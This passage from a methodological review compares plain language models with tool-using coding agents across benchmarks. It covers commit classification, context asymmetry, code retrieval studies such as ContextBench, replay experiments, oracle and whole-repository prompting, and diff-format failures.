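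For commits, the three agents had an 84%, 90% and 91% chance of performing within five points of their plain counterparts. For lines, the two Sonnet agents had an 83% and 86% chance of doing so, while the Mistral agent had a 51% chance of being more than five points worse than plain Mistral. For repositories, the Mistral agent had a 78% chance of being more than five points better than plain Mistral. The Sonnet agent with built-in calls had a 44% chance of beating plain Sonnet by that much, and the one with tagged commands had a 90% chance of performing within five points of plain Sonnet.

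The five-point equivalence band is wide for commits. Plain Sonnet made 11 errors on them, and an agent that avoided half of those errors would score only 4.3 points higher, so it would still count as equivalent. The statistical model also gives each item the same level of ease for all systems. It has no term for a commit that is hard from the message but easy from the diff, which is the kind of commit on which an agent should do better.

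### Failed prompts and cost

In the security reviews, whether plain Sonnet outscores the Sonnet agent with built-in calls depends on how the evaluator scores context overflow. The supplied context included whole discussion threads, and for 6 of the 135 reviews it was too long for Sonnet's window of about 200,000 tokens. Plain Sonnet gave 77 correct answers. If the evaluator leaves out the 6 overflows, it scores 77 of 129, or 59.7%, slightly above the 59.3% of the Sonnet agent with built-in calls. If overflows count as wrong answers, it scores 77 of 135, or 57.0%, which is below that agent's score. Neither agent's score changes, because no agent overflowed.

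The apparent advantage of the other Sonnet agent also depends on counting overflow as wrong. Under that rule, Härtel gives it a 67% chance of being more than five points better than plain Sonnet. Its lead is 6.7 points with the failed prompts counted as wrong, but 4.0 points without them, which is inside the equivalence band. Plain Llama drops to 61.5% under the same rule but still scores above two of the three agents, so the paper overstates the result when it claims that all the plain models fall below the agents.

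Avoiding overflow is a real benefit of agents, but a person using a plain model could get much of that benefit by shortening long threads. These six failures are therefore not evidence that agents judge security comments better.

The three agents also cost 1.2 to 3.2 times as much as the plain models. An average item cost 2.6 cents with plain Sonnet and 6.7 or 8.5 cents with its agents, while Mistral's cost rose only from 0.44 to 0.51 cents. These averages cover all four tasks. The ratio is probably higher for short commit messages, because a plain model's cost depends almost entirely on the length of its prompt. When the supplied context exceeded about 30,000 tokens, the Sonnet agent that used tagged commands became cheaper than plain Sonnet, because it read only parts of the material.

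### Disagreements with the labels

For 254 of the 648 items, at least two of the six main configurations disagreed with the reference label. (The name-only variant and the one without reasoning did not count.) Härtel examined 100 of these by hand:

| Task | Examined | Label should change | Label is right | Guidelines are ambiguous | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 34 | 7 | 6 | 18 | 3 |
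| Reviews | 28 | 20 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Repositories | 23 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Commits | 15 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 17 | 40 | 6 |

The systems were clearly wrong in only 17 cases. Many of the ambiguous cases came from overlapping categories. For example, when a commit tidies up test code, the guidelines for labelling lines don't settle whether "test" or "refactoring" is correct. Most of the review labels that should change came from earlier work that did not use the surrounding discussion when labelling.

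These proportions are not the error rate for all the labels, because Härtel looked only at items where systems disagreed with the label and so missed wrong labels that the systems reproduced. The diagnoses are also one researcher's judgement. The commit results are still in doubt, because all 15 commit disagreements were in the sample and 6 of those labels should change, which is more than the two or three commits that separate plain Sonnet from its agents. The disputed `isEmpty` commit, for example, is labelled "corrective", meaning a bug fix, so a system that reads the diff and correctly calls it a cleanup is marked wrong. Labels made with less information can therefore lower the score of a better informed system.

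### Whether parity favours the agents

Härtel argues that parity is a stronger result for agents because they find their own context. This hardly applies to the lines, where both systems started with the relevant part of the diff. It applies only partly to the reviews, where the agents had to open the saved files of pull request data but Härtel had already decided what to collect.

For commits and repositories, the agents had to find their own material, but this was not hard. One `git show` is enough for a commit, and the README and file list are the first things anyone sees on opening a project.

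The alternative interpretation is that the agents had more information but gained little from it. This fits the evidence better for the commits, where the agent could read the commit message and much more but still got slightly fewer answers right.

The way the commits were labelled may explain this. They come from *Boosting Automatic Commit Classification Into Maintenance Activities By Utilizing Source Code Changes* (Levin and Yehudai, 2017). Levin labelled about 100 commits from each of 11 Java projects, often using the projects' issue trackers. If the message or issue was too vague to label a commit confidently, Levin replaced it with another from the same project. This procedure favours commits with informative descriptions, for which a plain model needs the code least.

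There was also little room for improvement, even for a system that read the diffs perfectly. Yehudai independently labelled 110 of the commits and agreed with Levin on 79% of them, rising to 94.5% after they discussed the guidelines. The systems in Härtel's study matched Levin's labels on 89% to 94% of commits, nearly as often as Yehudai did after that discussion.

Code helped weaker classifiers on the same data. A keyword search of the messages reached 56% accuracy, while Levin and Yehudai's best model reached 76% by combining word frequencies with the kinds of code change in each commit. Härtel describes that model as trained on commit messages, which omits the code changes. A language model can get much more out of a message than a keyword search can, so it has less to gain from the code.

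A general agent did about as well as a plain model, at up to 3.2 times the cost. The similar performance still matters to someone who wants to avoid preparing context for many kinds of items.

### Older models and a different task

Härtel ran the experiments in April 2026, but with models that were already old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and Llama 3.3 in December 2024. Härtel did not run Llama as an agent because it was too unreliable at calling tools. Newer models handle tools better, so the agents' results may understate what agents can do now. Newer plain models would also do better, since a window of a million tokens would probably prevent most of the overflow. On the commits, neither kind of system could improve much, because two people agreed on the labels 94.5% of the time.

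Repository access still matters for a newer model when the task depends on it. Fattha and colleagues gave all their language-model methods the same task prompt, and the files that a fix will change are hard to guess from an issue alone. Besides Haiku 4.5, they tested the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026. Its F1 was 0.362 without the repository, well above Haiku's 0.199, and 0.714 when it could explore the repository. The gain was 0.35, compared with 0.40 for Haiku in the same harness. As with Haiku, not all of the gain is due to access. But Sonnet 4.6 gained nearly as much as Haiku despite starting from a much higher score, whereas on the commits the older Sonnet gained nothing from a whole repository.

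## Code that is available, read and used

Härtel's agents could open any file in the repository, yet they classified commits no better than a plain model that had only the commit message. The accuracy figures don't show whether the agents read a lot of code that didn't affect their answers or read hardly any code. To find out, an evaluator has to check separately what a system could have read, what it did read and what affected its answer.

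### Kinds of context asymmetry

For a single item, let P be the information available to the plain model and A the information available to the agent. Information is available to a system if it is in the first prompt or if the system's tools could return it within the limits of the run. A context asymmetry exists when P and A differ.

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| P and A are equal | Both systems get one function, the plain model in its prompt and the agent in an otherwise empty folder |
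| A contains P and more | Both get part of a diff, and the agent also gets the repository |
| P contains A and more | The plain model also gets the code that calls the function, while the agent's folder holds only the function |
| P and A overlap | The plain model gets a snippet and a pull request discussion, while the agent gets a copy of the repository, which has no discussions |

When A contains P, the agent may lose because the extra material distracted it or because it never opened what it needed, but not because the evaluator withheld something from it. When P and A only overlap, either system may win because it had material the other lacked. The access effect then has no clear meaning, since moving from P to A both adds and removes information. Härtel's saved files of pull request data avoided this problem in the security reviews.

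The asymmetry can be larger for some items than for others in the same test. If the evaluator truncates diffs at a fixed length, the prompt contains all of a small commit but only part of a large one.

Tools can also produce information that no file contains. An agent that can run a project's tests has access to the list of failures, which a plain model lacks even with every file in its prompt. Giving both systems the same files gives them equal information only if the agent can't run code or the evaluator also gives the plain model the relevant output.

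### From the repository to the answer

A system's context window may hold only some of the information available to it, and only some of that may influence the answer. In the `isEmpty` example, the agent had access to the whole project. Its tools returned 1,950 tokens of text, and its answer probably depended on only the few lines containing the changed test and the code that showed what kind of list it was.

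For a plain model, what is available and what enters the window are almost the same, because the evaluator puts the supplied context straight into the prompt. For an agent they can be far apart, since the agent chooses what to open. Each level needs its own measurement:

| Level | How to measure it | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|
| Available | List the files, tools and permissions | Whether the system opened anything |
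| Read | Log what the tools return | Whether the text was relevant or affected the answer |
| Read and relevant | Compare the log with code that experts marked as necessary | Other code that would have served as well |
| Used | Add, remove or change something and see whether the answer changes | Everything the evaluator left unchanged |

*REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a file as accessed only if a command displayed some of its contents. A file that only appears in a directory listing does not count, and repeated readings of one file count once. This rule is sensible, but it treats seeing a single matching line from a search the same as seeing the complete file.

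Logs can also include code that the model no longer sees when it answers. Some harnesses summarise old tool results or, as *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) notes, discard them, so code that the agent opened early in a run may be missing from the final prompt. Saving the full prompt of every call would show whether the code was still there.

### How much of the relevant code agents find

*ContextBench* (2026) compares the code that agents find with code that developers marked as necessary. It has 1,136 issues from 66 repositories in eight programming languages, chosen from four existing benchmarks for their difficulty. The annotation worked as follows:

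1. A developer started from the fix in the source benchmark, traced the code it depended on, and marked as little as would suffice.
2. GPT-5 tried five times to write a fix from the marked code, without access to the rest of the repository. The annotation passed if at least one attempt passed the project's tests.
3. Another developer removed anything redundant, and the two agreed on a final version.
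4. If an annotation failed the test with GPT-5, other developers made up to two further attempts, after which all three reconciled their versions.

The annotations average about 460 lines in four files per issue. They are a form of oracle context, since the annotators knew the fix. A different fix might need different code, but this seems to be a small problem. For 82 issues with more than one working fix, annotations based on different fixes overlapped by 95% on average, measured as shared code divided by all the code in either annotation. A larger concern is that some of the hardest issues may have annotations that never passed the test with GPT-5.

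Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it had used to write it. Recall here is the share of the annotated code that is on the agent's list, and precision is the share of the list that is annotated code. These are the results on a subset of 500 issues:

| Harness and model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 47.2% |
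| Agentless, GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus, GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 51.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 53.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 36.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Devstral 2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 40.2% |

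All these systems could read the whole repository, but none listed more than 61% of the annotated lines. With GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the agent searches and reads with ordinary shell commands, had the highest line recall. The low precision is less worrying because the annotators deliberately marked as little code as possible, so an agent loses precision if it lists a whole function when three lines would do.

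Finding more of the annotated code did not reliably lead to more fixes. With GPT-5, Prometheus resolved the most issues, although its line recall was slightly lower than mini-SWE-agent's. Across the four models, those with higher recall mostly resolved more issues, but that may be because stronger models are better at both finding and fixing code.

The number of retrieval steps an agent takes is a poor measure of how much code it reads. In mini-SWE-agent, Devstral 2 averaged 22 retrieval steps per issue with about 12 lines each, while GPT-5 averaged 6 steps with about 119 lines. Devstral 2 therefore retrieved less than half as much code overall.

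*ContextBench* also logged what the agents opened as they worked. The share of annotated code that they read but left off their final lists was 18% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for Devstral 2. *ContextBench* interprets this as code that the agents found but failed to use. However, the list is the model's own account of what it used. A model might leave out a file that it read to rule out a possible cause, or include one that had no effect on the fix.

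An agent can overlook code that is available to it. In one issue, Django ignored time zone settings for several kinds of database. The OpenHands agent searched for a function name that occurs only in the MySQL code. It had seen the SQLite and Oracle folders in a directory listing and had reproduced the bug in SQLite, but it repaired only the MySQL code.

### Information that agents see and ignore

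Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents use a solution they come across. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, they added a file called `solution.sh`, containing a complete solution, to the agent's working folder. Depending on the model, the file appeared in the agent's command output in 53.4% to 98.2% of runs, but the agent opened or ran it in only 5.9% to 17.4%. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, adding the file raised the share of resolved issues only from 45.9% to 46.9%.

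The agents also ignored explicit descriptions, which are harder to miss than a file name in a listing. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, the planted solution was a command whose documentation said that it "returns the complete solution to this task". gpt-oss-120b saw this documentation in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity, but the experiment can't rule out that the agents judged a ready-made solution was not meant for them. The tested models are well behind the strongest current ones, which might behave differently.

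Li and colleagues made useful code harder to find instead. They altered the repositories in SWE-bench Verified without changing how the programs behaved:

- Imports, the statements through which one file uses code from another, now ran through a chain of four intermediate files.
- The file most relevant to the issue got a new name, a wrapper took its old place, and near-copies with small errors appeared beside it.
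- Constants moved from the code into separate data files.

Across eight models in mini-SWE-agent, the average share of resolved issues fell from 66.80% to 49.78%, while the average number of files accessed per issue rose from 4.77 to 13.24. Li and colleagues analysed the runs of two models in detail and found that, after searching or reading, both were also more likely to search or read again and less likely to start editing. They conclude that agents can reach more of a repository but fail to organise what they find.

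Part of the rise in files opened comes from the design, which spreads the same information over more files. An agent has to open more of them to learn as much as before, and some of the extra files may be the faulty copies. The rise alone therefore does not show that the agents read relevant code and failed to use it.

To test their explanation, Li and colleagues gave agents a general description of the alterations on a related set of tasks. GPT-5's success rate at restoring a missing link in an import chain rose from 11.1% to 81.9%. They did not tell the agents which file to edit, so the increase is good evidence that the agents had not understood the structure. But the description also contained new facts, such as the existence of decoy files and the meaning of certain file names, so it added information as well as helping the agents interpret what was already available.

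On the unaltered repositories, GPT-5 accessed only one file in 53.8% of the issues it resolved, and at most three in 88.0%. For most of these issues, access to the repository helped only by letting GPT-5 find a few files, which an evaluator could have pasted into a plain model's prompt.

### A full record that reviewers mostly left unread

Providing a good selection of the available material can help more than making more of it available. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, studied agents that review code written by other agents. Three coding agents each attempted 113 programming tasks, producing 339 sets of changes. Each set had a development record containing the task description and the coding agent's messages, commands and command output.

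GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the changes in two harnesses. It had the diff and the repository in one condition, and could also open the full development record in another. Luo and colleagues measured how many of 882 reference comments the reviews recovered. A model had written these comments by comparing each set of changes with a reference solution that the reviewers never saw.

Access to the full record raised average recall from 23.03% to 25.87%. Recall rose in four of the six combinations of coding agent and review harness and fell slightly in the two where GPT-5.6 Sol had also written the code. Luo and colleagues found that the reviewers' tool calls had returned only about 10% of the record's text.

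Reviewers did better with a shorter version of the record, which kept the task description and the agent's messages but left out the commands and their output. Recall reached 29.03%, even though the full record contained everything in the shorter version. In the most successful method, at 30.35%, the reviewer first turned the record into a list of questions linked to evidence, then checked them against the code. That method used 2.8 to 6.2 times as many input tokens as a review of the diff alone, so some of its advantage may come from the extra work.

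The comparison with the diff alone is also flawed because those reviewers did not receive the task description, which is part of the record. A reviewer who knows what the user asked for can notice that a feature is missing, so a few sentences of task text may account for some of the gain. Luo and colleagues could have measured how much by adding a condition with the diff, the repository and the task description. They also did not measure how many of the reviewers' other comments were wrong, so the higher recall does not establish that the reviews were better overall.

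### One simulation, delivered in two ways

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) traced information from its source to the answer. Their agents worked with output files from PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator, not a codebase. Because PHREEQC is deterministic, the researchers could rerun every simulation and check exactly what each agent had computed.

The test had 158 multiple-choice questions, each describing a simulation and asking for one fact about its output, usually a number. The agent wrote an input file, ran the simulator, PHREEQC, and chose one of four options. PHREEQC always writes a report, and if the input file specifies this, it also writes selected quantities to a second file with more digits than in the report.

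In the inline condition, the harness pasted the report into the tool result, truncating it if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In the contents condition, the harness returned a list of the report's sections with their line numbers, and the agent had to open sections to read them. The contents condition lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 loss had an interval of 0.9 to 14.9 points and was not significant after correction for testing five models. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no detectable change.

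To locate the loss, Zhang and colleagues re-ran 11,007 simulations. For the 137 questions with numeric answers, they measured three rates:

- Build is the share of runs in which one of the agent's simulations printed the correct value.
- Exposure is the share of those runs in which the value then reached the agent, from either file.
- Closure is the share of runs with exposure in which the agent chose the matching option.

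These combine into accuracy:

accuracy = build × exposure × closure + share of runs answered correctly without seeing the value

| Model | Condition | Build | Exposure | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Inline | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Inline | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Inline | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
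| GPT-5.4 | Contents | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the correct value about as often in both conditions. In the contents condition, they lost accuracy after that step because they saw the value less often and chose the right option less often when they did see it. GPT-5.4 lost accuracy in the same two ways, but its simulations were correct more often in the contents condition, which offset most of the loss in its final score.

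The GPT models often did not open the report. In the contents condition, GPT-5.2 skipped it in 60% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.4 in 42%, compared with 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the GPT models skipped the report, they mostly answered from the second file. On one question about acidity, the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was one of the options, and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, dropped the last digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

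Zhang and colleagues did not establish why the GPT models tended to use the second file instead of the report. Convenience is a plausible reason. In the pH example, the second file was 315 bytes and contained the quantity the agent had requested, while the report was 6,957 bytes. The agents usually created a second file in the inline condition too, but the report was already in their context. The closely spaced options were not the cause, since GPT-5.4 also skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions without options.

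#### The paired replay

The two conditions so far came from separate runs, so the agents might have run different simulations. Zhang and colleagues removed this difference for GPT-5.2 by replaying 131 of its inline runs:

1. They stopped each run after its first successful simulation, before the model received the result.
2. They rebuilt the files and the conversation up to that point.
3. They continued the run once with the report inline and once with only the list of contents. Both continuations had the same system prompt, files, reading tools and number of remaining steps, and neither could run the simulator again.
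4. They repeated the pair of continuations three times.

GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 280 of 393 continuations when the report was inline and in 243 of 393 when it was given the list of contents instead, a drop of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). The drop was just as large for the 115 reports short enough to paste in full, so report length does not explain it. On the 84 questions for which the saved report contained the correct value, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.7%.

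#### The instruction that worked

Telling the agents how to round didn't help, which suggests that poor rounding was not the problem. GPT-5.2 still skipped the report in 55% of runs and had a closure rate of 81.5%. Under another instruction, the agents had to treat the report's values as authoritative, read the relevant section before answering, and not answer from the other files. GPT-5.2 then never skipped the report, its closure rate rose to 98.8%, and its accuracy returned to the inline level. GPT-5.4 rose from 73.4% to 81.6%, above its inline scores.

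Pasting the report whenever it was short enough also solved most of the problem, with no added instruction. The rounding errors lowered accuracy only because neighbouring options differed in the last digit, so the 9.4 points are a poor guide to the likely loss on a coding task.

The replay does show that having the same files available does not guarantee seeing the same content. Both continuations had the same files and could open the report with one command. Similarly, if an evaluator puts a function in a plain model's prompt and a copy in the agent's folder, the plain model is certain to receive it, but the agent has to open the copy. An evaluator who wants equal exposure should also put the function in the agent's first prompt.

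### Replaying a run on a repository

A similar replay could measure the effect of exposure to relevant code. The evaluator would stop an agent's run after a search located a relevant file but before the agent opened it. In one version, the harness would add the relevant lines to the search result, and in the other it would return only the file's path. Everything else would stay the same, including the agent's freedom to open the file later. A third version could add irrelevant code of the same length to check whether a longer prompt alone changes the answer. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) includes such placebos among the changes an evaluator can make to a saved run.

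The evaluator could also test whether an answer depends on particular lines by changing them. In the `isEmpty` example, one continuation might show an ordinary list, and another might show a list type defined by the project, for which the old and new tests give different results. If the agent answered "no" both times, its answer probably did not depend on the type of list. The file in the repository would need the same change, because the agent might otherwise open it and find a contradiction.

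A repository is harder to freeze than a simulator's output, because the state of a run can include running programs and random numbers as well as files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this on a benchmark whose tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. When they restored 24 saved states, 9 continued differently from the original run with tools failing 5% of the time, and 20 did with tools failing 20% of the time. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed, so comparing copies would not have exposed the error. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and once they saved that too, every restored run matched the original.

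An evaluator should therefore continue some runs without changes and compare them with the original. The differences did not affect the final grades in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, so it is unclear how often they would distort a benchmark score. If the model's answers vary between calls, the evaluator also has to repeat each continuation and compare averages.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation because it examines a single decision. It keeps the run up to that point fixed, edits only the text the model sees, and samples the model's next action several times with the original text and with the edited text. This could show whether displaying a few lines of a file makes an agent more likely to open the rest, but not whether the final answer improves, because an agent that doesn't open a file at one step may still open it later.

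## Comparisons that give both systems the same code

A replay shows whether a particular piece of code changed a particular answer. To measure the loop effect over a whole benchmark, an evaluator can give the plain model and the agent the same code and compare their scores. Evaluators approach this in four ways, and each of them tilts the comparison:

| Design | What the evaluator does | How it distorts the comparison |
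|---|---|---|
| Oracle context | Puts the files that the real fix changed into the plain model's prompt | The plain model knows where the fix goes but may lack other code it needs |
| Whole repository | Puts all the project's code into the plain model's prompt | Most of the prompt is irrelevant, and large projects need trimming |
| Masked repository | Hides everything except the relevant code from the agent | The agent has nothing to search for and usually can't run the program |
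| The agent's reading | Copies the code that the agent opened into the plain model's prompt | The plain model gets the results of a search it did not do |

### The files that the real fix changed

Oracle context comes from SWE-bench, the collection of GitHub issues that Jimenez and colleagues published in 2024. Its oracle setting gave a plain model the files that the real fix had changed. Another setting selected files with BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, here the issue. The oracle setting tests whether a model can write a fix when given the files to change. It doesn't represent real use, because nobody knows which files a fix will change before writing it.

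The two systems get only roughly the same code in this design, because the plain model receives just the files that the fix changed and the agent normally keeps the whole repository. If the fix depends on a function in another file, only the agent can look it up. But a plain model that receives three files can infer that all three need changes, while the agent has to work out which files to change.

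*SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large comparison of this kind. It contains 417 tasks from 30 projects that run on graphics processors. The plain model received a description of the task, the project's README and the full contents of the changed files, apart from tests. It replied once with search-and-replace edits, each quoting a passage and giving its replacement. The agent got the description and the repository, and could build and run the code. A task counted as solved if the final code passed tests that neither system had seen.

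| Model | Plain, with oracle context | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 49.2% | 58.3% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 47.6% | 58.0% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 38.5% | 56.7% | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.3% | 55.3% | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.4% | 43.3% | 21.9 |

The table leaves out older models, which Chen and colleagues could not re-run after revising the tasks. Each figure comes from a single run.

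Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' advantage to feedback from running the code. That is plausible, but the agents could also read files that the fix left unchanged, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Testing an agent that could read files but not run anything would help separate them. All of GPT-6-Astra's patches applied and compiled in both settings, so malformed edits and build errors do not explain its advantage as an agent. Its failures were patches that did not pass the tests.

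The agents also used far more computation. GPT-6-Astra used about 2.4 million tokens per task as an agent, roughly 50 times the 49,000 it used as a plain model. The experiment does not show how much of the nine-point gap a plain model could close by using some of those extra tokens for further attempts.

Oracle context is not always the best selection for a plain model either. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make code in three Python libraries run faster or use less memory, with 102 tasks based on real improvements. Plain models received either the oracle files or files chosen by BM25, and three of the models also ran as agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a working patch with a measurable effect on running time in 2 tasks with the oracle files, 13 with the BM25 files and 15 as an agent. The agent's advantage therefore shrinks from 13 tasks to 2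 when the plain model gets the BM25 files instead of the oracle files.

The counts are small, and the other two models did not show the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Flash completed 13, 14 and 18 tasks, and GPT-5.2 completed 4, 0 and 15. Still, an evaluator who reports only results from the oracle prompt can't assume they are the plain model's best.

### The whole repository in the prompt

If the prompt contains the entire project, the plain model has everything the agent could read, and nobody has to choose files. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Putting It All into Context* on SWE-bench Verified, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a two-million-token context window.

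Even that window could hold the full repository for only 21.2% of the issues. Jiang and colleagues raised the share to 85.0% by removing tests, comments, documentation and files in other languages. For the rest, the model first ranked files by likely relevance, using only the issue and the list of file names, and the prompt included as many of the top-ranked files as would fit. The files that needed changing were present in 98.8% of cases.

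Trimming the code a model sees can cause trouble later, because a search-and-replace edit has to quote the file exactly. *Skip the Compressor* (2026), a study of ways to shorten that code, reports that one model saw a compressed version of a file and then rewrote a line that did not exist in the file itself. Removing comments is a milder change. In a test on 100 issues, Gemini solved 32% with comments removed and 27% with them left in, a difference that could easily be chance.

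The prompt asked Gemini to restate the relevant code, reason step by step and then write its edits. These are the results on the full set of issues:

| Model | Repository in the prompt | Agentless | CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |

The 38% came from Gemini, which wrote eight patches for each issue. A procedure borrowed from Agentless then ran tests on the patches and picked one by majority vote. Agentless, which scored 32%, also had eight patches per issue and the same selection procedure. It follows a fixed sequence of stages and does not let the model decide what to do next. Readers often take these scores as a plain model beating an agent, but neither system quite fits that description. CodeAct, from the OpenHands project, is the tool-using agent in this comparison, and it had one run.

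Without the selection step, the method solved 32% of 100 randomly chosen issues with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 51% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are closer to what a plain model can do and are still above CodeAct's 18.8% and 46.4%, but the smaller sample makes them uncertain by about five points either way.

CodeAct's low score with Gemini 1.5 Pro may be due more to its harness than to a weakness of agents in general. Agentless, designed for other models, solved only 11.0% with Gemini 1.5 Pro at first because it could not parse many of the model's replies. It reached 32.0% after Jiang and colleagues adapted it. They did not report adapting CodeAct similarly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CodeAct solved 58.0%, against 48.6% when Claude wrote patches from six files that Gemini had selected. Claude's context window was too small for the whole-repository design, so they could not test that design directly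 with Claude.

Filling the prompt was also the most expensive method, at about $2.60 per issue, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. A single prompt of more than a million tokens can therefore cost more than an agent's many calls. Jiang and colleagues estimate that caching would lower the cost to about $0.73 for repeated questions about the same code.

### A study with the opposite result

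Nine months later, *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reported that plain models failed almost completely at the same kind of task. The test used 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Each prompt was 64,000 tokens long and contained every file that the real fix changed, plus other code that BM25 had ranked highly. GPT-5-nano solved none of the issues from these prompts, but it solved 31% as an agent in mini-SWE-agent, the simple shell-based harness.

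| | Jiang and colleagues | Raju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model run both ways | Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano |
| Code in the prompt | Most of the repository, often over a million tokens | The needed files and filler, 64,000 tokens |
| Form of the answer | Search-and-replace edits | A diff with line numbers |
| Patches per issue | Eight, with tests to choose one | One |
| Plain model | 38.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0% |
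| Same model in a harness | 32.0% in Agentless, 18.8% in CodeAct | 31% in mini-SWE-agent |

GPT-5-nano is the only model that Raju and colleagues ran both as a plain model and as an agent. They also report 7% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B as a plain model and 30.3% for DeepSeek-R1-0528 as an agent, but those results differ in both model and method, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the method.

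General weakness in GPT-5-nano is unlikely to explain its score of zero, and so the conflict. The model is small, but it scored 31% as an agent, well above the 18.8% that Gemini 1.5 Pro got in CodeAct. The harnesses and the sets of issues differ, so these scores don't prove that GPT-5-nano is the better programmer. It could still be much worse than Gemini at using a long prompt.

Irrelevant code does seem to hurt. Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025), in *LongCodeBench*, gave plain models the files that a fix changed, mixed with random files from the same project, in prompts of six different lengths. Each length had its own 100 issues:

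| Share of issues solved | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 19% | 15% | 3% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 25% | 22% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The longer prompts came from different and often larger projects, whose bugs may be harder, so the declines for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro may not be due to length alone. Testing the same issues at every length would have isolated the effect of length. Jiang and colleagues kept the issues and the length fixed and changed where in the prompt the files that needed changing appeared. In prompts of a million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% of the issues when those files came first, 28% when their position was random and 26% when they came last. With 100 issues, these differences could be due to chance.

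But irrelevant code can't explain why the two bug-fixing studies disagree, because Gemini was given far more of it and did better. Raju and colleagues also didn't test GPT-5-nano on the needed files without filler, so their results can't show whether the filler made it fail or it would have scored zero anyway.

#### Writing a patch by hand

The answer format is a more convincing explanation. In a standard diff, each block of changes starts with a header that gives line numbers and the number of lines in the block. A plain model has to get these numbers right without being able to check them. Among the failures, Raju and colleagues found headers with wrong line numbers and patches for files that did not exist. An agent doesn't have to write these headers, because it edits the file with a command, reads any error message and tries again, and the harness computes the diff at the end.

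Other studies confirm that models are bad at this kind of counting. *To Diff or Not to Diff* (2026) found that edits in formats based on line numbers were far less accurate than complete rewrites of the code, even when every input line was numbered. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) found that strong models generated search-and-replace edits more reliably than standard diffs, while small open models struggled with every format. GPT-5-nano's score of zero may therefore partly reflect trouble writing diffs rather than fixing bugs. Raju and colleagues could have estimated how much by asking for search-and-replace edits, or by correcting the headers automatically and rerunning the tests.

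*LongCodeBench* contains a similar hint. Rando and colleagues also set multiple-choice questions about whole repositories, after removing those that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code. GPT-4.1 answered 80% of these correctly at a million tokens, yet it fixed only 1% or 2% of bugs at any length, even the shortest, 32,000 tokens, so length probably doesn't explain the failures. Fixing a bug is harder than answering a question, but the prompt also asked for a patch with line numbers, which may have contributed.

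The instructions also affect how many bugs a model solves. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved at most 6% of the bugs in *LongCodeBench*. When Jiang and colleagues told the same model to reason first, it solved 32% of the random sample, and without that instruction it solved 9%. The two studies used different bugs, but one missing instruction could account for most of the gap between 6% and 32%.

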